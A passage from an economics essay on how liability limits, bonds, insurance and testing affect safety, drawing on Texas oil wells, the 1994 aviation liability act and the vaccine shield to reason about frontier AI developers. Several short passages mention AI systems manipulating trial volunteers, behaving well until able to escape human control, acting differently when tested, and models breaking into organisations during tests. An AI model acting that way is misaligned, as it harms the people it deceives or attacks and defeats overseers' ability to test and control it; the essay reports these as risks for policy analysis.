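A 1998 Supreme Court ruling gives better evidence. *United States v. Bestfoods* narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up a toxic site when its subsidiary cannot. Some regional appeals courts had held parents liable merely for having the ability to control the subsidiary, while others already used a narrow rule, so the decision gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses this difference to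 compare each affected plant, before and after the ruling, with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Its sample covers 6,953 parent companies.

Over the next five years, the newly protected plants put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so the extra pollution came from taking less care rather than producing more. The increase was mainly in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

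An increase of 5–9% is moderate and concerns routine pollution, not disasters, but it resulted from a fairly technical change in who pays after a bankruptcy. Similarly, a technology giant's wealth matters for AI safety only if victims can collect from it. If a parent company worth $500 billion put its riskiest models in a subsidiary with $3 billion, and courts respected the separation, the parent could expect to lose no more than the subsidiary.

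### What happened when Texas required insurance

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happens when a government removes this advantage. Texas oil and gas producers could pump a well dry, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug it. Two-fifths of them had revenue below about $86,000 a year, while a single abandoned, unplugged well did roughly $120,000 of damage, mostly by threatening groundwater. Boomhower warns that the damage figure rests on strong assumptions.

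In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which is a guarantee, usually from an insurer, that money will be available for the cleanup. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose their deadlines. This let Boomhower compare companies that already had to post a bond with similar ones that did not yet.

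Many small companies left the industry, while the biggest ones barely reacted. The table shows the percentage of producers that left in each 12-month period from March to February.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (bond required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
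| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The companies that left tended to have the worst environmental records, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Much of their production continued under new owners. Among the smaller producers, 12.8% of the best leases passed to an unrelated company in the year of the change, compared with 3.9% in the years around it. Output at the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5% once they had to post a bond. Some of the lost output came from high-cost wells that may have been doing more harm than good.

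The number of wells that departing companies abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are the least certain, for two reasons. They are statewide totals, because half of the accident records did not reliably identify the driller, and they compare the periods before and after the law passed, which was nine months before any company had to comply.

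This is strong evidence that companies unable to pay for their harm take too little care, and that some of them are in business only because they don't have to pay. Losing those companies can be good for society. The lesson carries over imperfectly to AI, because a startup that closes may take an original idea with it, whereas another driller can take over a good well. The price of a bond also includes the insurer's own costs, so requiring one can drive out some companies whose benefits exceed their harm.

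The bonds still covered only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021), and the state had nearly 8,900 wells with no solvent owner in 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Raising bond amounts becomes harder once an industry is full of financially weak companies. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes regulators who fear that stricter demands would bankrupt drillers and mining companies and leave taxpayers with the cleanup. That is a reason to settle the rule for AI before many undercapitalised developers depend on not having one.

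### Can frontier developers pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined whether the main AI companies could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay would depend on whether investors put in more money just after a disaster.

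These figures date from 2025, when OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion for the year. Fortune reported that its annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion by the end of November 2026. But The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so the high revenue does not mean that OpenAI has $20 billion to spare.

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concluded that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort safety decisions more than a company's inability to pay does. The simple model counts only what a company owns today, but a developer also stands to lose its future profits and its founders' chance to achieve their ambitions. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

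That is persuasive for a $20 billion disaster, but Trout chose that figure based on what insurers can cover, not on how much harm AI might do. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a developer could spend another $50 million to halve the chance of a $125 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. This would prevent $125 million of expected harm, but a developer with $20 billion in assets would reduce its own expected losses by only $20 million, so it would not spend the money. It would need more than $50 billion in assets to gain from the spending. No developer could pay for harm on the scale of the pandemic.

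### Insurance, and what insurers will cover

A company has no reason to insure against damages it will never pay, so supporters of insurance usually want to make it compulsory. Suppose the entrant with $1 billion must buy $10 billion of cover. An insurer that can check the entrant's precautions charges the expected loss, which is $200 million with no safeguards, $100 million with $50 million of testing, and $20 million with the full $120 million programme. Adding the safety spending gives total costs of $200 million, $150 million and $140 million. The entrant now chooses the full programme because its total cost is lowest, and it no longer has a $120 million advantage over a rich competitor.

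If the insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it has to charge both the same. The entrant then spends nothing on safety, since it no longer risks even its own $1 billion. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Compulsory insurance therefore improves safety only if insurers can judge it well.

Insurance has a mixed record with such risks. Trout reports that insurance against frequent, small pollution has sometimes increased it, while insurance against catastrophic spills and leaks appears to have reduced them. Insurers have priced the risk of nuclear accidents reasonably well. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only that industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on the results. But insurers were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the pandemic. Frontier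 AI partly resembles both the nuclear case and these surprises, because experts have named many of the dangers but nobody has the loss records that insurers normally use to calculate a price.

In 2025, few insurance policies mentioned AI. Brokers generally expected ordinary technology, general liability and cyber policies to cover the small losses seen so far, such as those from false answers or copyright infringement. Because courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, insurers had a reason to exclude AI explicitly, and more of them were doing so. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies.

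Most insurance already excluded large disasters. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure exclusion would apply to the regional power cut in the example. Insurers asked to cover such risks would probably refuse or charge more than 10% of the insured amount each year. For $10 billion of cover, that is over $1 billion a year, although a careful developer's expected loss in the example is only $20 million. At that price, an insurance requirement would shut out almost every entrant, including careful ones.

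The effect of an insurance requirement therefore depends heavily on its design. Trout expects a broad requirement, with many companies each buying perhaps $100 million of cover, to do little for safety, because insurers would compete for customers and put little effort into inspecting them. The better version would apply only to a few major developers and only to catastrophes. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly, and would bar each of them from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. A joint insurer would have the money and the motive to investigate its members, but it would also give established developers a say in the terms on which a new competitor gets cover, which is a serious drawback for entry.

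Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that courts never hold liable has nothing to insure. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of their harm. However, Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

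Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends another arrangement for AI, modeled on the nuclear industry's. The developer alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. The limit makes the risk easier to insure, but it also recreates the original problem, because under a $5 billion cap even the richest developer has the incentives of one with only $5 billion, unless the insurer's inspections make up the difference. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, objects that such a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims, not to prevent disasters.

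*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover risks too large for any private insurer and charge developers a compulsory fee based on how dangerous their systems are. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the danger in surveys designed to reward honest answers. A company would then pay for risk before a disaster, whatever its assets. However, the government would have to price risks about which experts disagree enormously, a task that liability was supposed to avoid.

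### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

Weil would keep that decision in the courts. If an AI system caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company responsible would pay compensation for the injuries and punitive damages for the catastrophic risk it took. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Nobody intended the deception, and a more capable system with the same fault might cause far more harm.

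The method works only if near misses are common. Suppose courts can collect at most $20 billion from a developer in one case, and the catastrophe would cost $16 trillion. If 800 near misses occur for every catastrophe, charging $20 billion for each covers the whole expected harm. If only ten occur, each award would have to be $1.6 trillion. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

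The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. As Weil notes, a system that understands its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Near misses can also go unnoticed, as they did at two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. A developer that faced $20 billion in damages if it reported a near miss would have a strong reason not to report it.

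Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that never happened. Even if they could, the Constitution might prevent them from awarding damages based on that estimate. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful. Under that guideline, a break-in that did $5 million of damage would support less than $50 million in punitive damages. Weil's idea is a sensible way to make companies take small accidents seriously, but it is unlikely to make them pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

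### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already use a similar system to protect the customers of failed insurance companies.

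A developer that has $4 billion in assets and could cause the $10 billion disaster would still spend nothing on safety by its own calculation, because it has only $4 billion to lose. But its competitors now stand to lose the other $6 billion. Their expected bill is 2% of that, or $120 million, without safeguards and $12 million with the full safeguards, so the safeguards would save them $108 million. The safeguards would cost the developer $120 million and reduce its own expected damages by $72 million, leaving it $48 million worse off. If its competitors paid it between $48 million and $108 million to adopt them, both sides would be better off.

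In practice, the other companies might put pressure on the developer instead of paying it. Friedman's plan relies on companies monitoring one another, sharing safety techniques and agreeing on standards, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. To do this well, they would need access to each other's research. They would also have a financial reason to keep out risky newcomers and to describe any newcomer as risky. An entrant would take on a share of the liability for disasters caused by companies it cannot control.

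Another weakness is that the formula relies on computing power and revenue, which are easy to measure but poor indicators of how careful a company is. A developer that doubles its safety budget would owe the same share as before. Friedman thinks the cleanest way to limit moral hazard is probably to make a company use up its own money before the others pay, which preserves whatever incentive it had to be careful. But Friedman also considers having the others pay sooner, because a company close to a major safety breakthrough might be worth keeping alive. That company would then have even less to lose from causing harm, unless it had to repay the others over time, as Friedman suggests it might. The plan would leave victims with more money, but its effect on safety depends on how well competitors can supervise one another.

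### Requiring tests before release

Another approach is to find the harm while it is still small enough to pay for. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel to make its algorithm. More novelty makes the product more valuable but its side effects less predictable. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once or first test it on a small group, and in the model this test reveals the harm exactly.

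Let u be the algorithm's value, N the number of people using it, and φ² the harm it does to each person. After adjusting for the number of users, releasing the algorithm is good for society if u is at least (N + 1)φ², where the extra φ² is the developer's own share of the harm. An unregulated developer considers only that share and releases whenever u is at least φ². Full liability makes the developer pay Nφ² as well, so it releases the algorithm exactly when doing so is good for society.

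If damages cannot exceed the developer's revenue, the limit distorts the developer's incentives only before the harm is known. At that stage, the developer weighs all of the possible revenue against only part of the possible harm, so it releases untested algorithms too readily and chooses the wrong level of novelty. Once the harm is known, the developer pays in full if the harm is less than its revenue. If the harm is greater, damages would take all the revenue, so the developer withdraws the product.

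Compulsory testing removes that gamble. Guerreiro and colleagues show that testing combined with limited liability gives the best outcome for society whenever testing is worthwhile. When it isn't, the only loss from requiring it is the delay, which is small if the test is short compared with the product's life. Testing followed by official approval does not give the best outcome without liability, because the developer still chooses an algorithm that is too novel. In some cases, though, society does best with a more novel algorithm than an unregulated developer would choose, because it can test the product and withdraw it if the harm is too great.

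This is the most promising answer to the problem of limited assets, since nobody has to collect trillions of dollars. Its weakness is that it assumes a small test is safe and reveals every danger. A trial with a thousand users could show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice. It might not reveal a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, or a danger that appears only when millions of people use it. The test itself can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. For hazards of that kind, the developer must also be able to pay for accidents in its own laboratory.

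## What did the 1994 limit on liability do to small aircraft?

Economists can test some of this theory against the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA), which ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old and left it in place for newer ones. Production then recovered and flying became safer, though the Act was probably only partly responsible for the recovery. People who want to limit liability elsewhere cite the Act as a success, but the most detailed study of its effect on safety measured the care taken by pilots and owners, not by manufacturers.

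### The collapse of the light-plane industry

General aviation is all civil flying outside the airlines, from crop-dusting to business jets. Most of its aircraft are small planes with a single piston engine. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Sales of piston planes fell from about 14,000 to 555. Cessna, until then the largest maker of piston planes, stopped building them in 1986. Beech cut its production drastically, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

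Lawsuits became much more expensive over the same period. A study commissioned by the industry's trade body, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), put the cost of claims and legal defense at $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Courts across the country had adopted strict product liability in the 1960s and 1970s, and no federal law limited how old a plane could be when its maker was sued. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that at least one suit concerned a 47-year-old plane. Cessna's chief executive told Congress that the company was spending almost $25 million a year on lawsuits while building no piston planes.

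Manufacturers also argued that they were paying for other people's mistakes. Beech reviewed 203 crashes over four years and found that government investigators had blamed none of them on its design or manufacturing. Yet the average claim was about $10 million, and each accident cost Beech an average of $530,000 in payments and legal fees. In a case the industry often cited, a pilot illegally overloaded a two-seat Cessna and crashed into a building, severely injuring a small boy who was riding without a seat or belt. When the pilot failed to pay a $750,000 judgment, Cessna had to pay $1 million.

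In 1987 Beech, Cessna and Piper said that liability cost them between $70,000 and $100,000 for every plane they built. *Rhetoric and Reality*, by the political scientists Tarry and Truitt (1995), explains why this figure is misleading. The companies took the year's liability costs for every plane still flying and divided them by the number of new planes. A company that pays $20 million a year in liability costs for a fleet of 100,000 planes, and builds 200 new ones, can report a cost of $100,000 per new plane, although it pays only $200 a year for each plane in the fleet.

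Cessna owed damages for its old planes whether or not it built any more, so those damages were not in themselves a reason to close the factory. The relevant cost was the liability Cessna could expect from each new plane over that plane's life. Old claims can still hold back production by using up the cash a company needs for new designs, or by pushing it into bankruptcy. That is plausible for Piper but less convincing for Beech and Cessna, which were together making about $100 million a year when Congress debated the Act, much of it from business jets and other work.

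### Recession, fuel and a glut of used planes

Tarry and Truitt concluded that lawsuits were "not the sole or even the most important cause" of the decline. The industry had already had a similar bust, when production fell from nearly 16,000 aircraft in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970. They argue that the boom of the late 1970s was bound to end in a bust too. High inflation encouraged dealers to buy planes, hoping to resell them at a profit. Veterans hurried to take subsidised flying lessons before the government could end the subsidy, and flight schools ordered extra planes to teach them. Fuel prices soared in 1979, banks' prime lending rate reached 19% in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982.

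Buyers in the 1980s could also choose from thousands of used planes built in the previous decade, many of them good for 30 years or more, and new models offered few improvements. Congress repealed a tax credit that had made planes cheaper for businesses. Some customers built their own planes from kits, and kit planes outnumbered factory-built ones among new single-engine registrations between 1989 and 1992. Manufacturers moved into business jets, which earned higher profits and attracted fewer lawsuits because professional pilots flew them. Their total sales revenue rose even as their production of small planes collapsed.

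Even the head of the main pilots' association, which later campaigned for the Act, wrote in 1988 that lawsuits were a symptom. He blamed bad business decisions and "some lousy products". He added that if the industry had been selling 20,000 or more good planes a year, its insurance cost per plane would have been about the same as in the mid-1970s.

Recession cannot explain the whole decline, however. After the bust of 1970, production reached a new peak within eight years. After 1982, the economy grew for most of the next twelve years, but light-plane sales did not recover. The glut of used planes could explain some of that delay, and liability probably explains some too. Tarry and Truitt themselves accept that lawsuits made the decline deeper and perhaps longer, but nobody has separated the causes well enough to say by how much.

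Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute the 90% fall in sales to liability costs. They estimate that the fleet, with few new planes coming in, aged enough to raise the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. If they are right, a rule meant to make planes safer had the opposite effect by keeping people in old ones. But recession, fuel prices and the glut of used planes also caused part of the fall in sales, so liability can fairly be blamed for only a matching share of the additional accidents.

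### What Congress changed

The Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 8, and President Clinton signed it in August 1994. It is a statute of repose, a law that ends liability a fixed number of years after a product is sold. For aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not in scheduled passenger service, the limit is 18 years from the day the manufacturer delivers the plane to its first buyer or to a dealer. A replacement part gets its own 18 years from the day a mechanic installs it, so the maker of a new propeller on a 30-year-old plane is still liable for the propeller.

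Because the average plane was more than 20 years old, the Act immediately ended manufacturers' liability for about 65% of the fleet, and that share rose to about 85% over the following decade, according to *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008).

Congress made four exceptions to the limit. A manufacturer remains liable if it knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, or withheld required information from it. Patients on a medical flight can still sue, as can people who were not on board, such as someone whose house the plane hits. A manufacturer must also honour any written warranty that lasts longer than 18 years.

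A California appeals court applied the first exception when it refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Bell under the Act. A 22-year-old Bell helicopter had crashed in 1998 when part of its tail rotor failed, killing four people. Bell had asked the FAA to allow longer intervals between maintenance on that part without disclosing at least five military crashes that involved it.

Congress had two main reasons for thinking the limit was fair. First, the FAA approves each design and manufacturing process, requires an inspection every year, and can ground a whole fleet if it finds a fault, so any serious defect a plane had when it left the factory has probably come to light after 18 years of flying. Second, pilots were willing to give up the right to sue. Their association told Congress that 92% of them supported the Act because they believed it would bring cheaper planes and better technology. Helland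 and Tabarrok take this as a sign that the old system did pilots more harm than good. That is a reasonable inference for pilots, but friends and relatives who flew as their passengers lost the same right without being asked.

### Lawsuits, production and new companies after 1994

The Act clearly reduced litigation. Cessna's general counsel said in 1997 that the company was facing fewer than half as many new suits a year as in the five years before the Act. Another manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits fell from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80 in 2001, though some of that fall may have come before 1994. But Rodriguez reports that lawyers turned to businesses the Act often did not protect, and that insurance premiums tripled for some repair shops, flying schools and rental firms.

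Production recovered too. American companies shipped 2,816 general aviation aircraft in 2000, three times as many as in 1994, and shipments of piston planes rose nearly fourfold. Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995. Cessna opened a new piston-plane factory in Kansas in 1996 and had shipped 3,000 planes from it by the time of the GAO report. GAMA counted 25,000 new manufacturing jobs and said companies had raised their spending on research and development by more than 150%.

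GAO asked six experts what had caused the recovery in manufacturing, and they put the Act first. This is fairly weak evidence, since the panel included officials from the manufacturers' and pilots' associations, both of which had campaigned for the Act. The experts also credited the strong economy of the 1990s and fractional ownership, in which several companies or individuals buy shares in one business jet. Cessna had promised to resume production if the Act passed, and state and local governments gave it free land, tax relief, subsidised training and $20 million in cash for doing so. Tarry and Truitt suspected that Cessna's factory was partly the result of a political bargain.

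The timing of damages is another reason to doubt that the Act made new planes much more profitable. Suppose a plane flies for 40 years and its manufacturer expects to pay the same amount in damages each year. At an interest rate of 8%, the years after the eighteenth account for only about a fifth of the present value of those payments. The Act left the manufacturer of a new plane liable for the other four-fifths. Prices are consistent with this. If liability had added $100,000 to the price of each plane, the Act should have made planes noticeably cheaper, but the average price of a new piston plane rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. Manufacturers said they were selling more advanced models, which explains some of the increase. Rodriguez notes that a Cessna 172 cost $3,000 less in 1997 than in 1986 after inflation, a small saving compared with the sums the industry had complained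 about.

The benefits went mainly to companies that had been building planes for decades. Cirrus, a newer manufacturer whose planes carry a whole-aircraft parachute, had no old planes in service, so the Act could not protect it from lawsuits over its own planes until they began to turn 18. Before 1994, a new company had an advantage over Cessna and Piper because it had no claims over old planes to pay. Cirrus may have gained indirectly if suppliers of engines and parts became more willing to sell to small manufacturers, but relief from lawsuits over old planes does little to explain why it entered the market.

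Unison Industries, which makes ignition systems, is a better example of how liability for old products can hold back new ones. Before 1985 it was developing an electronic ignition that would have improved engine performance and cut maintenance costs. It shelved the project because it feared that lawyers would use the better system as evidence that its existing ones were defective. After the Act passed, Unison spent about $3.4 million bringing electronic ignition to market, and told Congress that it would not have done so without the Act. Unison had reason to say this because it wanted the law to stay in place, but its fear was reasonable, since lawyers can ask why a company didn't make a safety improvement earlier.

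The recovery was only partial. Manufacturers delivered 1,782 piston planes, 594 turboprops and 854 business jets in 2025, according to Monitor Daily. Those figures cover manufacturers worldwide (AVweb, *GAMA Sees Steady General Aviation Third-Quarter*), yet the piston total is only about an eighth of what American companies alone sold in 1978. Piston deliveries fell by 3.1%, to 786, in the first half of 2026 (GAMA, 2026). Cirrus led all airplane manufacturers in that period (Daleo, 2026, *GAMA’s Latest Report Shows Strength in GA Shipments and Billings*). If lawsuits had been the main constraint on sales, three decades of relief should have brought the industry closer to its old size.

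### How pilots responded when they could no longer sue

The economists Helland and Tabarrok used the Act to study moral hazard among pilots and owners of small planes, for whom the right to sue works like insurance. This moral hazard is normally hard to measure because a change in liability affects manufacturers and users at the same time, in opposite directions.

Their model shows the problem. Let e be the user's care, q the manufacturer's care, p(e, q) the probability of an accident, L the loss, and s the share of the loss that the manufacturer pays. The user chooses e to minimise

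g(e) + (1 − s)p(e, q)L,

where g(e) is the cost of the user's care. The manufacturer chooses q to minimise

C(q) + s p(e, q)L,

where C(q) is the cost of its own care. Society does best when each side takes the whole loss into account, but the two shares add up to one, so at most one side can. Cutting s makes the user more careful and the manufacturer less careful, and accidents may rise or fall.

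GARA removes half of this problem because a manufacturer designs and builds a plane before selling it, so it cannot make the plane less safe when its liability ends 18 years later. In the model, q stays the same while s falls to zero, and any change in accidents must come from users.

The economists combined the FAA's register of more than 210,000 aircraft with government accident records for 1982 to 2003. They drew a sample of 20,000 planes, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the results to match the true share among all planes, 13%. They then compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones before and after the Act, a method called difference-in-differences. Older planes might have more accidents simply because of their age, so they also adjusted for the normal effect of age, the model, the year of construction, the owner and the type of use.

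The 2008 working paper's preferred estimate is that losing the right to sue cut a plane's chance of an accident by 11.2%, from a baseline of about 0.7% a year. Other ways of adjusting for age gave reductions of 10–19%. A second test, using only the years after the Act, when planes lost coverage one by one as they turned 18, showed a drop of 11.6%. The published version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), raised the main estimate to 13.6%, the figure Tabarrok gives in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

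Several checks in the working paper support the result. When the economists pretended that the Act had passed in 1987 and used only data from before 1994, they found no effect. They also searched for the year in which accident patterns changed most sharply and found that it was 1994. The narrowest comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, showed a similar reduction of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

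Pilots and owners also changed their behaviour in ways that fit the theory. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67%. However, night flying was only 13% of hours to begin with, and the survey covered just two years after the Act. The evidence that owners flew fewer hours in total is weak.

To measure precautions, Helland and Tabarrok had to rely on accident reports, which underrepresent careful pilots because they have fewer accidents. They therefore looked separately at the one accident in ten that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, because a pilot's carefulness has less effect on the chance of such an accident. In this group, pilots of planes no longer covered by manufacturer liability were more likely to wear seat belts and to have filed a flight plan, and their planes were 14.5% more likely to have been inspected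 in the past year. Some of the extra maintenance may reflect greater caution among repair shops, which had become more attractive targets for lawsuits.

The 13.6% reduction is in accidents per plane per year, so it includes the effect of flying less. The Act lowered the activity level as well as raising the level of care, and the benefits lost when owners flew less or retired their planes have to be weighed against the accidents avoided.

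The number of lives the Act saved is much less certain. The working paper estimates about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year, assuming that fatal accidents fell as much as others. But its own breakdown shows a reduction only in minor accidents. This makes sense, because a pilot who might die in a crash already has a strong reason to avoid it, whoever pays the damages. Tabarrok's summary of the published version says that major accidents not involving mechanical failure fell too. This disagreement is a reason not to rely on the estimate of deaths.

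### The Bonanza's tail

The design that makes this study clean also prevents it from showing whether manufacturers build less safe planes when they expect their liability to end, which is the question that matters most for AI developers. The planes it followed past the age of 18 had all left the factory by 1985, when their manufacturers expected to be liable indefinitely.

Accident statistics do not settle this either. The rate fell from 10.67 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002, and it fell faster after the Act than before. Rodriguez reasonably concludes that the disaster some critics predicted did not happen. But the average plane was about 27 years old at the time of the GAO report, so these figures mostly describe planes built under full liability.

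A manufacturer's responsibility for safety also continues after the sale. It can investigate crashes, warn owners and offer repairs, but it has less reason to do so once its liability ends. Tarry and Truitt's main example is the Beech Bonanza, a popular plane that Beech introduced in 1947 with an unusual V-shaped tail. About 250 broke apart in the air, killing more than 500 people. An otherwise identical model with an ordinary tail broke up less than one-twentieth as often.

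Beech had plenty of warning. In the late 1950s federal investigators recommended redesigning or retesting the tail, and a group of owners had engineers design a reinforcement. An internal study in 1958 found that an ordinary tail would cost Beech $1,047 more per plane. The company blamed pilots, changed nothing and won every lawsuit until 1985, when an Alabama jury found the tail defective. Beech fixed the tail only after that verdict and another prominent crash.

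The plane in the Alabama case was 23 years old when it crashed, so the Act would normally have barred the suit. Rodriguez replies that Beech's conduct would have fallen under the exception for misleading the FAA. That is uncertain, because the government's own investigators had identified the weakness and told their superiors, and a company does not lose its protection merely by refusing to fix a problem the regulator already knows about. A better reply is that Beech would still have been liable for its newer Bonanzas, since a company that keeps selling a dangerous model can still be sued over the recent ones. The Act removes most of the legal pressure to fix a model once it is old and out of production, which is also when the company has the least commercial reason to spend money on it.

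### How far small planes resemble AI models

The Act limited liability for old planes still in use, a burden that AI developers mostly do not have. Planes built in the 1940s were still flying in the 1990s, and their manufacturers could not withdraw them from use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, and usually replaces it within a few years. An 18-year limit would therefore be almost irrelevant, while a limit short enough to matter might expire before anyone understood the harm. Models that anyone can download are more like old planes, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Unison's problem could also arise in AI, because a developer that releases a much safer model gives the victims of the previous one evidence that a safer design was possible.

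The improvement in pilots' behaviour depended on how much control they had over accidents. More than two-thirds of general aviation accidents result from pilot error, and defects in design or manufacturing cause only about 1%. Pilots are trained, licensed and sitting in the plane. The finding therefore applies better to a doctor who checks an AI system's advice than to the travel agency in the earlier example. Helland and Tabarrok warn that their result may not apply to products whose users know less about the risks.

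The hotel is like a person on the ground who is injured in a plane crash. Congress let such people keep suing no matter how old the plane was, so GARA is a poor precedent for a law that would stop strangers from suing AI developers.

Congress also relied on the FAA to find defects that lawsuits would no longer expose. American law does not require a government certificate or a yearly inspection for AI models. Congress could offer developers protection in return for accepting such duties, but the Bonanza's history suggests that a regulator may not be able to replace the courts. Government engineers found the weakness in the plane's tail in the 1950s, and Beech did not fix it until after it had lost a jury trial.

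## What did the 1986 shield do to vaccines?

Childhood vaccines offer a better test of whether a regulator can replace the courts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a vaccine before a company can sell it in the United States, and in 1986 Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits over side effects. Unlike the Act for small aircraft, this law created a fund to pay people injured by vaccines. Afterwards, the vaccine that had drawn the most lawsuits became much cheaper, and companies tested more new vaccines. But most of this testing seems to have been for a single disease, and policies that guaranteed more customers encouraged innovation at least as much as the shield did.

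### Lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine

In the early 1980s, American doctors vaccinated children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) with a combined vaccine known as DTP. The pertussis part had long been associated with convulsions and other neurological illness, and many more families began to sue. Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*, report that suits against three DTP manufacturers rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984, and that the average sum demanded rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million.

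Families rarely receive what they demand in lawsuits, so the price of the vaccine is a better guide to what the lawsuits cost. Manufacturers also sold DT, which was DTP without the pertussis part, and that part costs almost nothing to produce. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) therefore treated the price gap that opened after 1982 as the cost of liability. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 73 cents and a dose of DT cost 71 cents. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) later extended the comparison and found that the gap had reached $14.04 by 1986, about 96% of the price of DTP.

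The timing makes this convincing, but the gap may include more than liability. By 1986 only two companies still made DTP, so they may have been able to charge more because buyers had few alternatives. When Congress later taxed each dose to cover the expected cost of injuries, the tax on DTP was $4.56, well below $14. Legal fees and the unpredictability of jury awards probably explain some of the difference.

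Congress acted mainly because it feared shortages. Only two companies still made DTP vaccine, only one still made polio vaccine, and only one made the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). If one more company had stopped production, children could have been left without protection against a serious disease.

Lawsuits were probably not the main reason for the industry's long decline, however. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine*, an opinion piece that defends the shield, counts 26 vaccine manufacturers in 1967, 17 in 1980 and 8 in 1996. The number fell by nine before the surge in DTP suits, and the shield did not bring the lost companies back. Production and regulatory costs were rising, and vaccines earned less than other drugs. Only one company still made oral polio vaccine, even though the tax later charged to cover injuries from it was only 29 cents a dose, about 2%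 of the price.

*The National Childhood Vaccine Act* (1994), a Harvard student paper, argued that if liability was not why vaccines were disappearing, Congress should have kept it to preserve the incentive to make vaccines safer. This is a fair objection to the usual history of the Act, but it is less persuasive for DTP. The price of DTP had risen twentyfold, almost entirely after the lawsuits began, and Congress could reasonably worry about what its last two manufacturers would do.

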